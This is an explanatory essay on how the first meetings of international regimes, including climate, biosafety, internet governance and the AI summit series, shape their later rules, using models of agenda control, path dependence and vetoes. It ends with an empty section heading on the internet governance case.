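# How the agenda of the first meeting shapes later international AI governance regimes

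## What a first meeting decides, and the four regimes compared

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and recurring meetings through which states deal with one subject, such as climate change or trade in genetically modified organisms. At a regime's first meeting or round of meetings, someone decides who attends, what the problem is called, how the participants will reach decisions and what happens next. Some of these choices last for decades, while others are dropped by the second meeting. Governments have been building arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, largely through a series of summits, and it would be useful to know which of their early choices are likely to last.

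Two cases show how much early choices can differ in how long they last. In 1992 the negotiators of the UN climate convention attached to it a list, Annex I, of the countries they expected to cut emissions first. The list covered forty industrialised countries and economies in transition, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Governments argued over the line between listed and unlisted countries until 2015, when they adopted the Paris Agreement, which does not mention the annexes. The word "safety" in the name of the AI summits was dropped much sooner. The United Kingdom called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit, and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) referred to "future international AI Safety Summits". South Korea hosted the next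 meeting six months later as the AI Seoul Summit, and no host since then has brought the word back.

### Regimes, agendas and path dependence

Political scientists usually define a regime a little more abstractly than the opening sentence above. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines it as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how members make collective choices. The climate convention has all four. Its preamble states that most past emissions came from developed countries (a principle), and its third article states that those countries should therefore take the lead (a norm). The Annex I countries were to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels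 by 2000 (a rule), and a conference of all member states meets every year (a procedure). None of this has to be in a treaty. Levy, Young and Zürn's survey of research on environmental regimes counts informal principles and norms as well as formal ones.

Krasner's four parts help clarify what it means for an early choice to "last". Krasner calls a change in rules and procedures a change within the regime, and a change in principles and norms a change of the regime itself. By this standard the Paris Agreement is a mixed case, because it dropped the list but kept the principle behind it, that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", with a new qualification about national circumstances. The choice of 1992 was undone if judged only by the list, but much of it survived if judged by the principle. Krasner warns that such judgements are never easy. For example, when the world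 trade rules began to allow special treatment for poorer countries, rich countries described it as a temporary exception within the old regime, while speakers for the Third World saw a new principle.

Krasner also reports an objection that applies to every case below. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, held that regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interests shift, and that talk of regimes hides the power relations that actually shape what states do. If she is right, an early choice lasts only as long as powerful states still want it, and the first meeting just records what they wanted at the time. Krasner and most of the scholars in the same volume took a middle position. They held that regimes can have an effect of their own, but mainly where states acting separately would get a result that all of them like less than one they could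 have reached together.

Four more terms need definitions. A founding meeting is the first meeting, or first round of meetings, at which a regime's participants, subject and procedure were set. Its agenda is the list of matters participants may discuss and the order in which they discuss them. Framing is the description of a problem that determines which causes, harms and remedies count as relevant. Path dependence means that an early choice makes its alternatives harder to adopt later, even after the original causes of that choice are gone. Because of this last condition, a choice's survival is not evidence of path dependence if the states that originally wanted it are still powerful and still want it. In that case, Strange's explanation is sufficient.

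A written agenda can be a dull document. The United Nations' *Provisional Agenda* (1991) for the first session of the climate treaty talks has five items: opening, election of officers, organisational matters, preparation of the convention, and adoption of the report. Item four covers the whole substance of the negotiation. *Climate convention negotiations face difficulties, but 1992 target feasible, chairman says*, a news report on the session, records that delegates had hoped to leave with a preliminary draft. After eleven days they had agreed only on procedure and organisation, and they did not agree on working groups until the last hours.

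Item four, however, called for a "framework convention" with "appropriate commitments" and possibly "related instruments", so it already pointed to a general treaty followed by more detailed agreements. The UN General Assembly had written that form into the committee's mandate about six weeks earlier, so the delegates did not choose it at the meeting. Similarly, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recounts that the British government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023, eight weeks ahead. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The use of AI for good came fifth. In both cases, much of what the first meeting is said to have decided was in place before it began.

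### Five choices

The founding choices fall under five heads, and they need separate treatment because they do not share one fate.

1. Who attends. Participants from over 150 states took part in the climate talks. Bletchley had about 150 participants in the other sense: individual people, from 28 countries, the European Union, companies, universities and civil society, at the invitation of the host.
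2. How the problem is described. The Bletchley declaration mentions bias, privacy and many other concerns, but its work programme is for "frontier AI risk", and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The chair's summary notes that military use was not the main subject on either day.
3. How countries are classed. The climate convention has Annex I and also Annex II, a list of the developed countries that must provide money. The Bletchley declaration has no such lists. It may not stay that way: Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed a core track on advanced AI, with criteria for entry, and named fifteen countries and the European Union as potential members.
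4. How decisions are taken. The climate convention, in the text published by the United Nations (1992), left this to the first conference of its members, which was to adopt its own rules and could provide for majority votes. The AI summits have no voting rules. A host circulates a text and governments put their names to it or do not.
5. Which bodies are created. The climate convention set up an annual conference, a secretariat, two advisory bodies and a financial mechanism. At Bletchley the participating countries backed a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the United Kingdom presented its new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

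Velasco and colleagues, writing as advisers to future hosts, use a different list of five: hosting, secretariat, selection of participants, agenda and frequency of meetings. The two lists overlap considerably. They leave out voting, which makes sense for meetings where no votes are held. They give much more attention to the choice of host, which affects nearly everything else in a series of meetings without a permanent staff.

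### Four timelines

| Regime | Founding round | Later landmarks | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Treaty negotiations, 1991–1992 | Convention 1992; first Conference of the Parties 1995; Kyoto Protocol 1997; Paris Agreement 2015 | Treaties |
| Biosafety | Asilomar conference, 1975 | Cartagena Protocol 2000 | Scientists' meeting, later a treaty |
| Internet governance | World Summit on the Information Society, 2003 and 2005 | Internet Governance Forum, from 2006 | Forum without decisions |
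| AI | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul 2024; Paris 2025; New Delhi 2026; Geneva due in 2027 | Voluntary summits |

The climate regime has the most detailed record. The General Assembly created the negotiating committee on 21 December 1990, and the committee held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Curtain raiser*. The first decision of the first session, listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1991), set up subsidiary organs and divided the work among them. The committee finished the convention on 9 May 1992, and it came into force on 21 March 1994. The Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the convention's member states, first met in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995 (UNFCCC, *Berlin Climate Change Conference*). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits on the emissions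 of developed countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 put obligations on all countries but left each to write its own pledge.

Biosafety governance began outside diplomacy in February 1975, when a group of mostly molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on laboratory precautions. States did not negotiate a treaty on the subject until the 1990s. In January 2000 they adopted the Cartagena Protocol, which governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders.

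For the internet, the United Nations held a World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Tunis, governments could not agree on who should oversee the internet's technical core, but they agreed to ask the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum, which has met every year since 2006. The forum is multistakeholder, meaning it is open to companies, civil society and technical experts as well as governments.

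The AI series is the youngest and has moved fastest. It began at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023. At Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 drew participants from more than 100 countries, and the copy of its statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories. New Delhi followed in February 2026, and its declaration had 91 endorsements within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The fifth summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications'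 *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is to host the sixth in 2028.

### Which meeting was the first?

The second column of the table involves some judgement. UNFCCC's *Prologue to the Climate Change Negotiations*, the climate secretariat's own account, opens with the First World Climate Conference, a scientific gathering in 1979, and also displays the report of a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria. The convention's preamble, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, refers to the earlier Stockholm environment conference of 1972, although climate change was not on the agenda there.

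The findings depend on the starting date chosen. The climate regime produced its country list in its founding round if it is dated from 1991, but inherited the list if it is dated from Berlin in 1995. An analyst who picks the starting point after seeing which choices lasted can make almost any first meeting look decisive. The definition given earlier reduces this risk somewhat by placing the start at the point when participants, subject and procedure had all been set. The talks of 1991 and 1992 meet that test, but the conferences of 1979 and 1985 do not. Asilomar meets it only in part, because the scientists there described the problem but did not choose the states that negotiated a treaty two decades later or the rules under which those states worked. It therefore offers some evidence about framing and little about the other four choices.

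It is not yet settled which meeting will count as the first for AI. The British chair called Bletchley "the first of its kind", but older AI forums existed, including one at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A later rival is the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended. If states end up doing their serious work there, historians may treat Bletchley as an influential preliminary meeting, as Villach was for the climate regime.

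### Treaty, forum, summit

The four regimes also differ in how firmly they can bind their participants. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. Its text stays in force until they amend it or leave, so a list in an annex remains even if most members come to dislike it. Some treaty provisions still require little. The climate convention committed states firmly to a structure but only loosely to results, and IISD attributes its quick adoption partly to deliberately ambiguous wording and the absence of legally binding targets for cutting emissions.

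The Internet Governance Forum adopts no decisions that bind governments, so it has no commitments to preserve or break. The parts of such a forum that can last are the practice of meeting and the arrangements for who may speak.

AI summits produce declarations that governments endorse voluntarily. At Bletchley, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Velasco and colleagues think the loose format helped at the beginning, because each host could shape the meeting to its own priorities and so had a reason to invest political effort in it. That freedom also lets each host drop the previous host's priorities.

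Annex I was part of a treaty, while the word "safety" was only part of a title, and this difference in legal form might explain most of the difference in how long they lasted. Comparisons within a single regime are more informative because the legal form varies less. For example, the climate convention's country list and annual conference came out of the same negotiation and text. The Paris Agreement left out the list, but the conference still meets.

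## Why an early choice can last

Legal form cannot explain why the climate convention's annual conference lasted longer than its country list. Other explanations concern how groups make decisions. The order in which a meeting takes its votes can settle which option wins. Once a group has adopted an option, people build on it, and it becomes harder to leave. A rule that requires everyone's agreement lets a single member block any change to what is already in place. These mechanisms differ a good deal in how long they would make a choice last, as small worked examples can show.

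### The order of decisions

Suppose three delegations must choose the agenda for a new series of AI meetings by majority vote. The options are a safety agenda (S), limited to severe risks from advanced models; a broad agenda (B), which adds jobs, bias and other concerns; and an opportunity agenda (O), about spreading the benefits of AI. The delegations rank the options as follows.

| Delegation | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
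|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | B | O |
| 2 | B | O | S |
| 3 | O | S | B |

Delegations 1 and 3 prefer S to B. Delegations 1 and 2 prefer B to O. Delegations 2 and 3 prefer O to S. Every option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, and someone has to decide the order of voting.

Suppose the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the chair holds back O, S beats B and then loses to O. If the chair holds back S, B beats O and then loses to S. If the chair holds back B, O beats S and then loses to B. The option held back always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

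This assumes that delegations vote sincerely, meaning that at each vote they back the option they like better. If they look ahead instead, they can see that, with O held back, S would lose the final vote to O and B would win it. The opening vote between S and B is then a choice between O and B. Delegation 1 likes O least, so it votes for B against its own first choice, and B wins. The chair can still control the outcome but needs a different order, because holding back S now produces O and holding back B produces S. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) describes a theoretical literature in which an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. It argues that this literature covered only one type of agenda, and that the setter's influence grows again, even over strategic voters, once the analysis includes every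 type that common parliamentary practice allows.

The order of votes does not change the result if one option beats each of the others. If Delegation 3 ranked O first, then B, then S, B would defeat both rivals in any order. Fiorina and Plott ran experiments on committees whose members had relatively fixed preferences, and compared the results with the predictions of models from several disciplines. The most successful model predicted that committees would choose the option no majority would abandon. Where no such option existed, the committees' choices were still less erratic than some theorists had expected. A chair therefore has the most room to shape the outcome when majorities cycle, though perhaps less than the arithmetic above implies.

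Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tried the idea on a large flying club to which they belonged. The club was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

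Levine and Plott's method relied on votes between sets of options. For example, a club choosing a fleet of aircraft could vote first on whether the fleet should be large or small, or first on whether it should include any expensive aircraft. The two questions split the members differently and remove different fleets from later votes. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, an earlier working paper by Levine and Plott (1975), called these groupings "a major parameter in determining what a group will choose".

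A single club meeting proves little, since the members might have picked the same fleet under any agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran several series of laboratory experiments, and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Their model assumes that each voter follows one of several decision rules at random, which is more realistic than assuming that everyone votes sincerely or everyone votes strategically. They claimed only that controlling the agenda could be enough to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", and they did not yet know the boundaries of that range.

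Diplomats at a founding meeting often do not vote, which limits what we can learn about them from the flying club. Voting order can explain how a meeting reached one result when others were possible, but not why that result lasts. Suppose the chair held back O and O won. Delegations 1 and 2 both prefer B to O, so they could adopt B at the next meeting. For O to survive, something other than voting order has to stop this dissatisfied majority from reopening the question.

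### Increasing returns

An early choice may last because it reinforces itself. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which each step along a path makes another step along it more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns. Pierson's definition is deliberately narrow, in response to scholars who often use the term to mean little more than that history matters.

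The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the urn holds r red balls out of N, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/N. The expected share of red after that draw is (r + r/N)/(N + 1), which equals r/N. The best forecast of the final share of red is therefore always the current share.

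If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls out of three and the expected final share of red is 2/3. If it is black, the expected share is 1/3, so the colour of the first ball shifts the expected share by 1/3. The hundredth draw brings the total to 102 balls, and its colour shifts the expected share by only 1/102. The procedure is the same for every draw, so early draws matter more only because the urn holds fewer balls. In the long run, the colour drawn first is in the majority three times out of four.

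Pierson emphasises that nobody can predict the final mix, but that it settles down in every run. One hundred runs would probably give one hundred different stable mixtures. Pierson adds in a note that many social processes probably have only two or so stable outcomes, rather than a continuous range.

The result depends heavily on what is in the urn at the start. With ten red and ten black balls, drawing red rather than black first changes the expected share of red by 1/21 instead of 1/3. With ninety red and ten black, red will almost certainly dominate whatever happens in the early draws. If the balls stand for the interests and power that governments bring to a first meeting, the model allows for first meetings that hardly matter.

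In the urn exercise, the rules make the balls multiply, but an analyst of institutions has to name what causes an early choice to reinforce itself. The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four such causes in work on competing technologies, and Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, applies them to institutions.

Set-up costs are the most obvious reason an early choice can last. A government that has paid to create an office saves money by reusing it, because a replacement would need its own premises, staff and budget. Learning has a similar effect, since negotiators who have mastered one set of procedures would have to start again under another. Coordination matters because the value of a meeting to one state depends on which other states attend. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects a forum to become important sends senior people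 to it, and their presence helps make it important. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) puts expectations first, arguing that shared experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them.

Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to self-reinforcing processes than the economy. Political rules bind people who object to them, so leaving is usually harder than changing jobs. People in authority can rewrite the rules in their own favour, and a small early advantage may grow as a result. It is also hard to tell whether a policy is working. People tend to absorb information that fits their existing picture of a problem and filter out the rest, which is one way an early framing could persist without anyone defending it.

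The usual correctives are also weak. A poorly designed public body seldom has a competitor that can take over its work. Reform is hard on the politicians who undertake it, and the benefits go to their successors. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of the US pension system, he declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. International politics may be a partial exception, since a state that dislikes one forum can sometimes use another. Pierson names it as an area where models of competition can be useful.

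As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations. It identified 58 that had, at some point since the 1830s, enrolled more than one percent of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of these, 26 were still above the threshold at the end of the twentieth century. Forty of the 58 were founded before 1900, and ten of those forty were still above the threshold. This is impressive after a century of upheaval, though three quarters of the older group had fallen below it. The counts also don't show whether associations stayed large through self-reinforcement, with their size attracting members, or because people still wanted what their grandparents had wanted.

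The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence matters much. They argue that later regret does not make an outcome inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had. They also argue that if someone could see that a better option was available, investors would usually have backed it. Pierson replies that the first point may be right for a policymaker who wants advice, but not for a scholar who wants to know why things turned out as they did. On the second, he adds that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital for one. This seems right for international regimes, where no investor would profit from a better founding text.

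Self-reinforcing choices can still be reversed. Pierson gives the example of Britain's official move to the metric system, which was fairly easy, though harder than renaming a summit. The main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together, which a government can arrange.

### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can repeat a founding meeting under the same conditions and compare the results. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did something similar with pop songs. They built a website, often known as the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

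The site randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of bands and songs. In the social-influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues divided the social-influence group into eight "worlds". All songs began with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. Each world was in effect a rerun from the same starting point with a similar population.

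They ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in an order randomized for each participant. In the second, the social-influence group saw a single column with the most popular songs at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The worlds had identical songs and starting counts, and indistinguishable populations, so the differences between worlds came from the process itself, and better information about the songs could not have predicted them.

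Quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's popularity in the independent condition, still affected success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants a popularity ranking that the experimenters had inverted. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted.

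These results support few direct conclusions about diplomacy. The experiment had many participants, who took part only once, could not discuss the songs with each other and had almost nothing at stake. Each person's download counted equally. States are few, meet repeatedly, bargain and threaten, and some have far more influence than others. A state may have to live under a rule it dislikes, whereas a listener can ignore a disliked song even if it becomes a hit. The experiment also had no set-up costs and no vetoes.

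The experiment by Salganik and colleagues establishes that when people respond to one another's choices, the same starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes. Intrinsic merit limits the range of outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs. Salganik and colleagues also note that within any one "world", or separate group of participants, success looks predictable afterwards because the participants appear to agree about what is good. Historians of a regime also see only one world, in which most governments now use the same vocabulary, so they may conclude that this vocabulary was bound to win even if another could have succeeded.

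### Vetoes

An early choice can also last without becoming more attractive to anyone. Suppose three delegations are deciding how strict a rule should be, on a scale where 0 means no obligation. Their ideal points are 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers a rule closer to its own ideal.

If changing a rule requires unanimity, any existing rule between 2 and 9 is safe, because the delegation at 2 would block a stricter one and the delegation at 9 would block a looser one. Everyone can agree to change a rule outside that range. For example, all three delegations would gain from raising a rule at 1 to 2. Under majority rule, only a rule at 5 is safe, because the delegations at 5 and 9 would vote to raise anything lower, and those at 2 and 5 would vote to reduce anything higher.

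The outcome of a first meeting depends on what happens if it fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied a similar situation in public spending, in which one body makes a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back applies, such as zero spending or the previous year's budget. The proposing body usually cannot choose the fall-back, because the law sets it.

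At a founding meeting, the fall-back is no regime, which is 0 on the scale. Adopting a rule requires unanimity, and the delegation at 2 will accept only a rule that is closer to 2 than 0 is, which means one between 0 and 4. If the delegation at 9 writes the draft, it can therefore get a rule just under 4. If the delegation at 2 writes the draft, it can propose 2, and the others will accept because they prefer it to no regime. Whichever rule they adopt becomes the fall-back for the next meeting, and either one lies in the safe range. The rule will therefore be nearly twice as strict if the delegation at 9 writes the first text than if the delegation at 2 does, and this difference will last as long as the three delegations keep the same preferences.

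Under majority rule, the delegation that writes the first draft has more influence over the first agreement, but that agreement is easier to replace. The delegation at 9 can propose 9 and win with the vote of the delegation at 5, which is four steps from 9 but five from 0. At the next meeting, however, the delegations at 2 and 5 can replace 9 with 5, and no later majority will want to change that.

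A veto also preserves a rule after most members have turned against it, as long as one member still objects to changing it. Suppose the rule is at 4 and the delegation at 5 comes to prefer 8. Two of the three delegations now want a much stricter rule, but the delegation at 2 can still refuse. If the delegation at 2 instead comes to prefer 6, the safe range shrinks to between 5 and 9. The rule at 4 falls outside that range, so all three will agree to raise it.

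Governments accept such rules because a state will join a body more readily if the others cannot outvote it. Pierson mentions the European Union's unanimity requirements among the barriers that designers build to bind their successors and themselves. These barriers make change difficult, but they also allow cooperation that would not otherwise happen. Actual negotiations are looser than the model. States trade concessions across subjects and put pressure on holdouts, and consensus in practice is not quite the same as a formal right of veto.

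Unlike increasing returns, a veto does not grow stronger with time alone. If states' ideal points stay the same, a rule at 4 is no harder to change in its twentieth year than in its first. But those points may shift as states adapt to the rule. If a government exempts an industry, the industry grows and lobbies to keep the exemption, and the veto then protects an industry that the rule helped to expand.

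### The rival explanation

If Susan Strange's objection to regime theory is right, first meetings have very little effect. Powerful states with stable interests would write the first agenda and later shape the regime to serve those same interests, so the two would resemble each other even though the agenda did not cause the regime.

The models above can produce this result too. Under majority rule with ideal points at 2, 5 and 9, delegates might adopt a rule at 5 in the first year and still have it thirty years later. They would have ended up at 5 even if the first meeting had chosen 3 or 8, though an observer could easily attribute the rule's survival to the founding meeting. Similarly, in an urn that starts with ninety red balls, the first draw has little effect on the eventual mix.

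*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) criticises political scientists for borrowing models from economics that leave out power. It discusses Arthur's example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers must settle on a side of the road. In Arthur's account, small accidents, such as dogs running into the road, tip the balance until everyone drives on the same side. The paper points out that in Europe political decisions often determined the side. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, parts of Italy and elsewhere.

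The example also shows that power and path dependence are compatible. Belgians began to drive on the right because of French power, but they still do so two centuries after Napoleon's defeat because of coordination, since no driver gains by switching alone.

Early choices may partly determine who holds power later. Pierson notes that actors who obtain authority can use it to increase their advantage, until their opponents stop resisting openly. A state that looks dominant in a regime's third decade may owe some of its power to rules set in the regime's first year. If so, its current power is a poor guide to what would have happened without the founding meeting.

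### How open are critical junctures?

Political scientists who study institutions over long periods use the term "critical juncture" for a time when choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. They disagree about how open such a time has to be. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes the sociologist James Mahoney, who limits path dependence to sequences in which "contingent events" set off patterns with "deterministic properties". Contingent events are, roughly, those that earlier conditions did not determine, and on this view what follows them is nearly fixed.

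Capoccia and Kelemen define critical junctures as fairly brief periods when people's decisions are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome being studied. They agree with Mahoney that individual decisions matter, and contrast this view with older histories that describe junctures but explain the results by earlier conditions. They do not think the choice makes the outcome certain, because if its probability were already 1, a self-reinforcing process could not raise it further. They also count cases in which participants seriously considered a change but kept the old arrangement. Researchers who leave out these near misses will overrate founding moments.

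Their two main examples show how much the judgement can vary. One is Germany in January 1933, when the historian Henry Turner thought about a dozen men were free to choose. He thought a military regime was still possible but a return to full democracy was not, so even this very open moment had some options closed.

The other example is the European Union's legal system. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome allowed national courts to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. It brought the court a steady flow of cases, from which the court built a body of precedent. National judges gained an ally in the court, and litigants used it to pursue domestic disputes. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a critical juncture.

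They are much less sure about the court's rulings of 1963 and 1964, which held that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides conflicting national law. The rulings were necessary to what followed. But, as the rival explanation describes, the court had a constant interest in extending European law and plenty of cases through which to do it, so it could have ruled the same way later.

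To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a rough score with two parts. The first is the rise in the outcome's probability, divided by 1 minus the natural logarithm of the probability afterwards. In their example, a decision made years ahead raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, which gives about 0.33, while a last-minute decision raises it from 0.9 to 0.95, which gives about 0.05. The second part is the logarithm of the ratio of the effects' duration to the juncture's, so short junctures with long effects score highest. They do not expect anyone to calculate real scores, since nobody knows the probabilities, but the formula is still a useful reminder of what someone is claiming when they call a meeting decisive. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* similarly argues that, without a theory of causality, it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean by such claims.

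Capoccia and Kelemen stress that the same period may be a critical juncture for one institution and uneventful for related ones. A founding meeting could therefore be decisive for membership but unimportant for how the problem is described, or the other way round.

### Three tests

An early choice is more likely to have shaped a regime, rather than merely come first, if real alternatives existed at the start, an observable process reinforced the choice, and it outlived its original causes.

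An alternative counts as real only if it was available to participants and they took it seriously. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend studying options that decision-makers considered and narrowly rejected, and they warn against imagining consequences so far ahead that other conditions could not have stayed the same. Good evidence of a real alternative includes rejected drafts, rival proposals and records of close disagreements, but not a later critic's view of what delegates should have considered. The search also has to cover the weeks before the meeting, when a host or parent body may already have settled the question.

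The second test is whether someone can observe the mechanism working. Article 177 passes because observers can see the growing flow of cases, the accumulating precedents and the incentives of judges and litigants. For an international regime, the evidence might include staff whose jobs depend on an arrangement, negotiating groups that form around a classification, or governments that attend mainly because others do. An arrangement's survival is not enough to pass the test. If a veto keeps a rule in place, the evidence is instead a member that gains from the rule and an occasion on which that member blocked a change.

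The third test bears most directly on the rival explanation. Pierson points out that a choice can persist by its own momentum even though the factors that first favoured it "may have long since passed away". An analyst applies the test by stating the original causes and checking whether they are still present. If the same powerful states want the same thing for the same reasons, the arrangement fails the test, however old it is. If their interests or power have changed and the arrangement remains, the early choice probably has some effect of its own. Often only some of the causes have gone, and then it helps to compare many countries or years, as researchers have done statistically for the climate talks. Cases involving vetoes are the hardest to judge, because a choice may lose nearly all of its original supporters and still survive if one that remains can block any change.

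## Who may take part: the case of internet governance

In July 2002 governments let companies and civil society groups into the preparations for a UN summit on the information society, under rules that kept them out of the negotiations. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly gave permanent status to a forum where such groups take part alongside governments. The first decision may have led to the second. But engineers and companies were running the internet's core systems before diplomats took much interest, and the forum has never had the power to decide anything. Either fact alone might explain the later openness.

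### Before the diplomats arrived

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names such as un.org into those addresses. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists all the top-level domains, such as .org and .fr, and the computers that hold the records for each. Whoever approves changes to this file could in principle remove a country's domain, so governments came to care a great deal about it.

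For years governments had little to do with running the internet. According to Kleinwächter (2024), the computer scientist Jon Postel handed out the management of country domains in more than 100 countries by shaking hands with someone trustworthy, without involving any government. The Internet Engineering Task Force adopts technical standards by "rough consensus", and its members hum to show support instead of voting. In 1998 the coordination of names and addresses passed to a new Californian non-profit company, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). This suited the Clinton administration, which wanted the private sector to lead. Other governments got seats on an advisory committee, while the US Department of Commerce kept the final say over the root zone file.

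At the United Nations, by contrast, governments made the decisions and everyone else was excluded. Kleinwächter's article *Sailing Backwards* (CircleID, 2014) recalls that at the Vienna human rights conference of 1993, civil society groups were in the basement while governments met on the floor above, behind guarded gates. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) brought the two arrangements together, as many governments wanted more say over the internet and civil society groups wanted more say at the United Nations.

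### The rules of July 2002

As with the climate talks and Bletchley, an earlier decision had narrowed the choice. In December 2001 the General Assembly encouraged non-governmental organisations, civil society and the private sector to take an active part in the preparations, but left the terms to a preparatory committee of governments. The secretariat drafted rules modelled on those of other recent UN conferences, and consultations with diplomats in Geneva resolved most points. Three days before the first meeting, the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Preparatory Committee* (2002) still listed the chapter on non-state participants as unsettled.

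The preparatory committee for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva from 1 to 5 July 2002. WSIS counted 969 participants, 607 of them from 142 member states. According to WSIS's *Report of the First Meeting of the Preparatory Committee* (2002), governments set up a subcommittee on the summit's themes, which was open to observers, and another on its rules, which was closed to them. As a result, observers were absent when governments decided how observers could take part.

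Under the resulting rules, accredited organisations and companies could observe public meetings. They could speak only if the chair invited them and the meeting approved, and only on questions in which they had "special competence". If too many asked to speak, they had to form groups and choose spokespersons. Only states and the European Community could negotiate.

An earlier draft would have let observers into the committee's deliberations, not only its public meetings. Cammaerts and Carpentier (2005), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Full Participation in a Global Context*, report that governments dropped this version after some of them persistently opposed it. Pakistan and China, they write, made clear that they, not organisations often in opposition to them, represented their citizens. Germany and Canada took the other side and later got around the rules by putting civil society representatives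 on their own national delegations.

Governments also controlled accreditation. The secretariat assessed each applicant and the committee of states decided. China recorded its view that any government could oppose a particular organisation. Once granted, however, accreditation covered all later preparatory meetings and the summit itself, unless governments decided otherwise. Accredited organisations therefore had a continuing standing that guests at AI summits lack, because those guests need an invitation from each new host.

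Speaking for about 100 civil society organisations at a press conference on the last day, Girard called the outcome "disappointing" (Girard 2002, *Civil Society and the World Summit on the Information Society*). He particularly objected to the accreditation of individual companies, arguing that trade associations already represented industry and that a single firm answers mainly to its shareholders. Some of the strongest advocates of open participation therefore wanted business to have less access. The groups nevertheless decided to stay in the process and press for better rules at the next meeting.

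### Arguments over the room, 2003–2005

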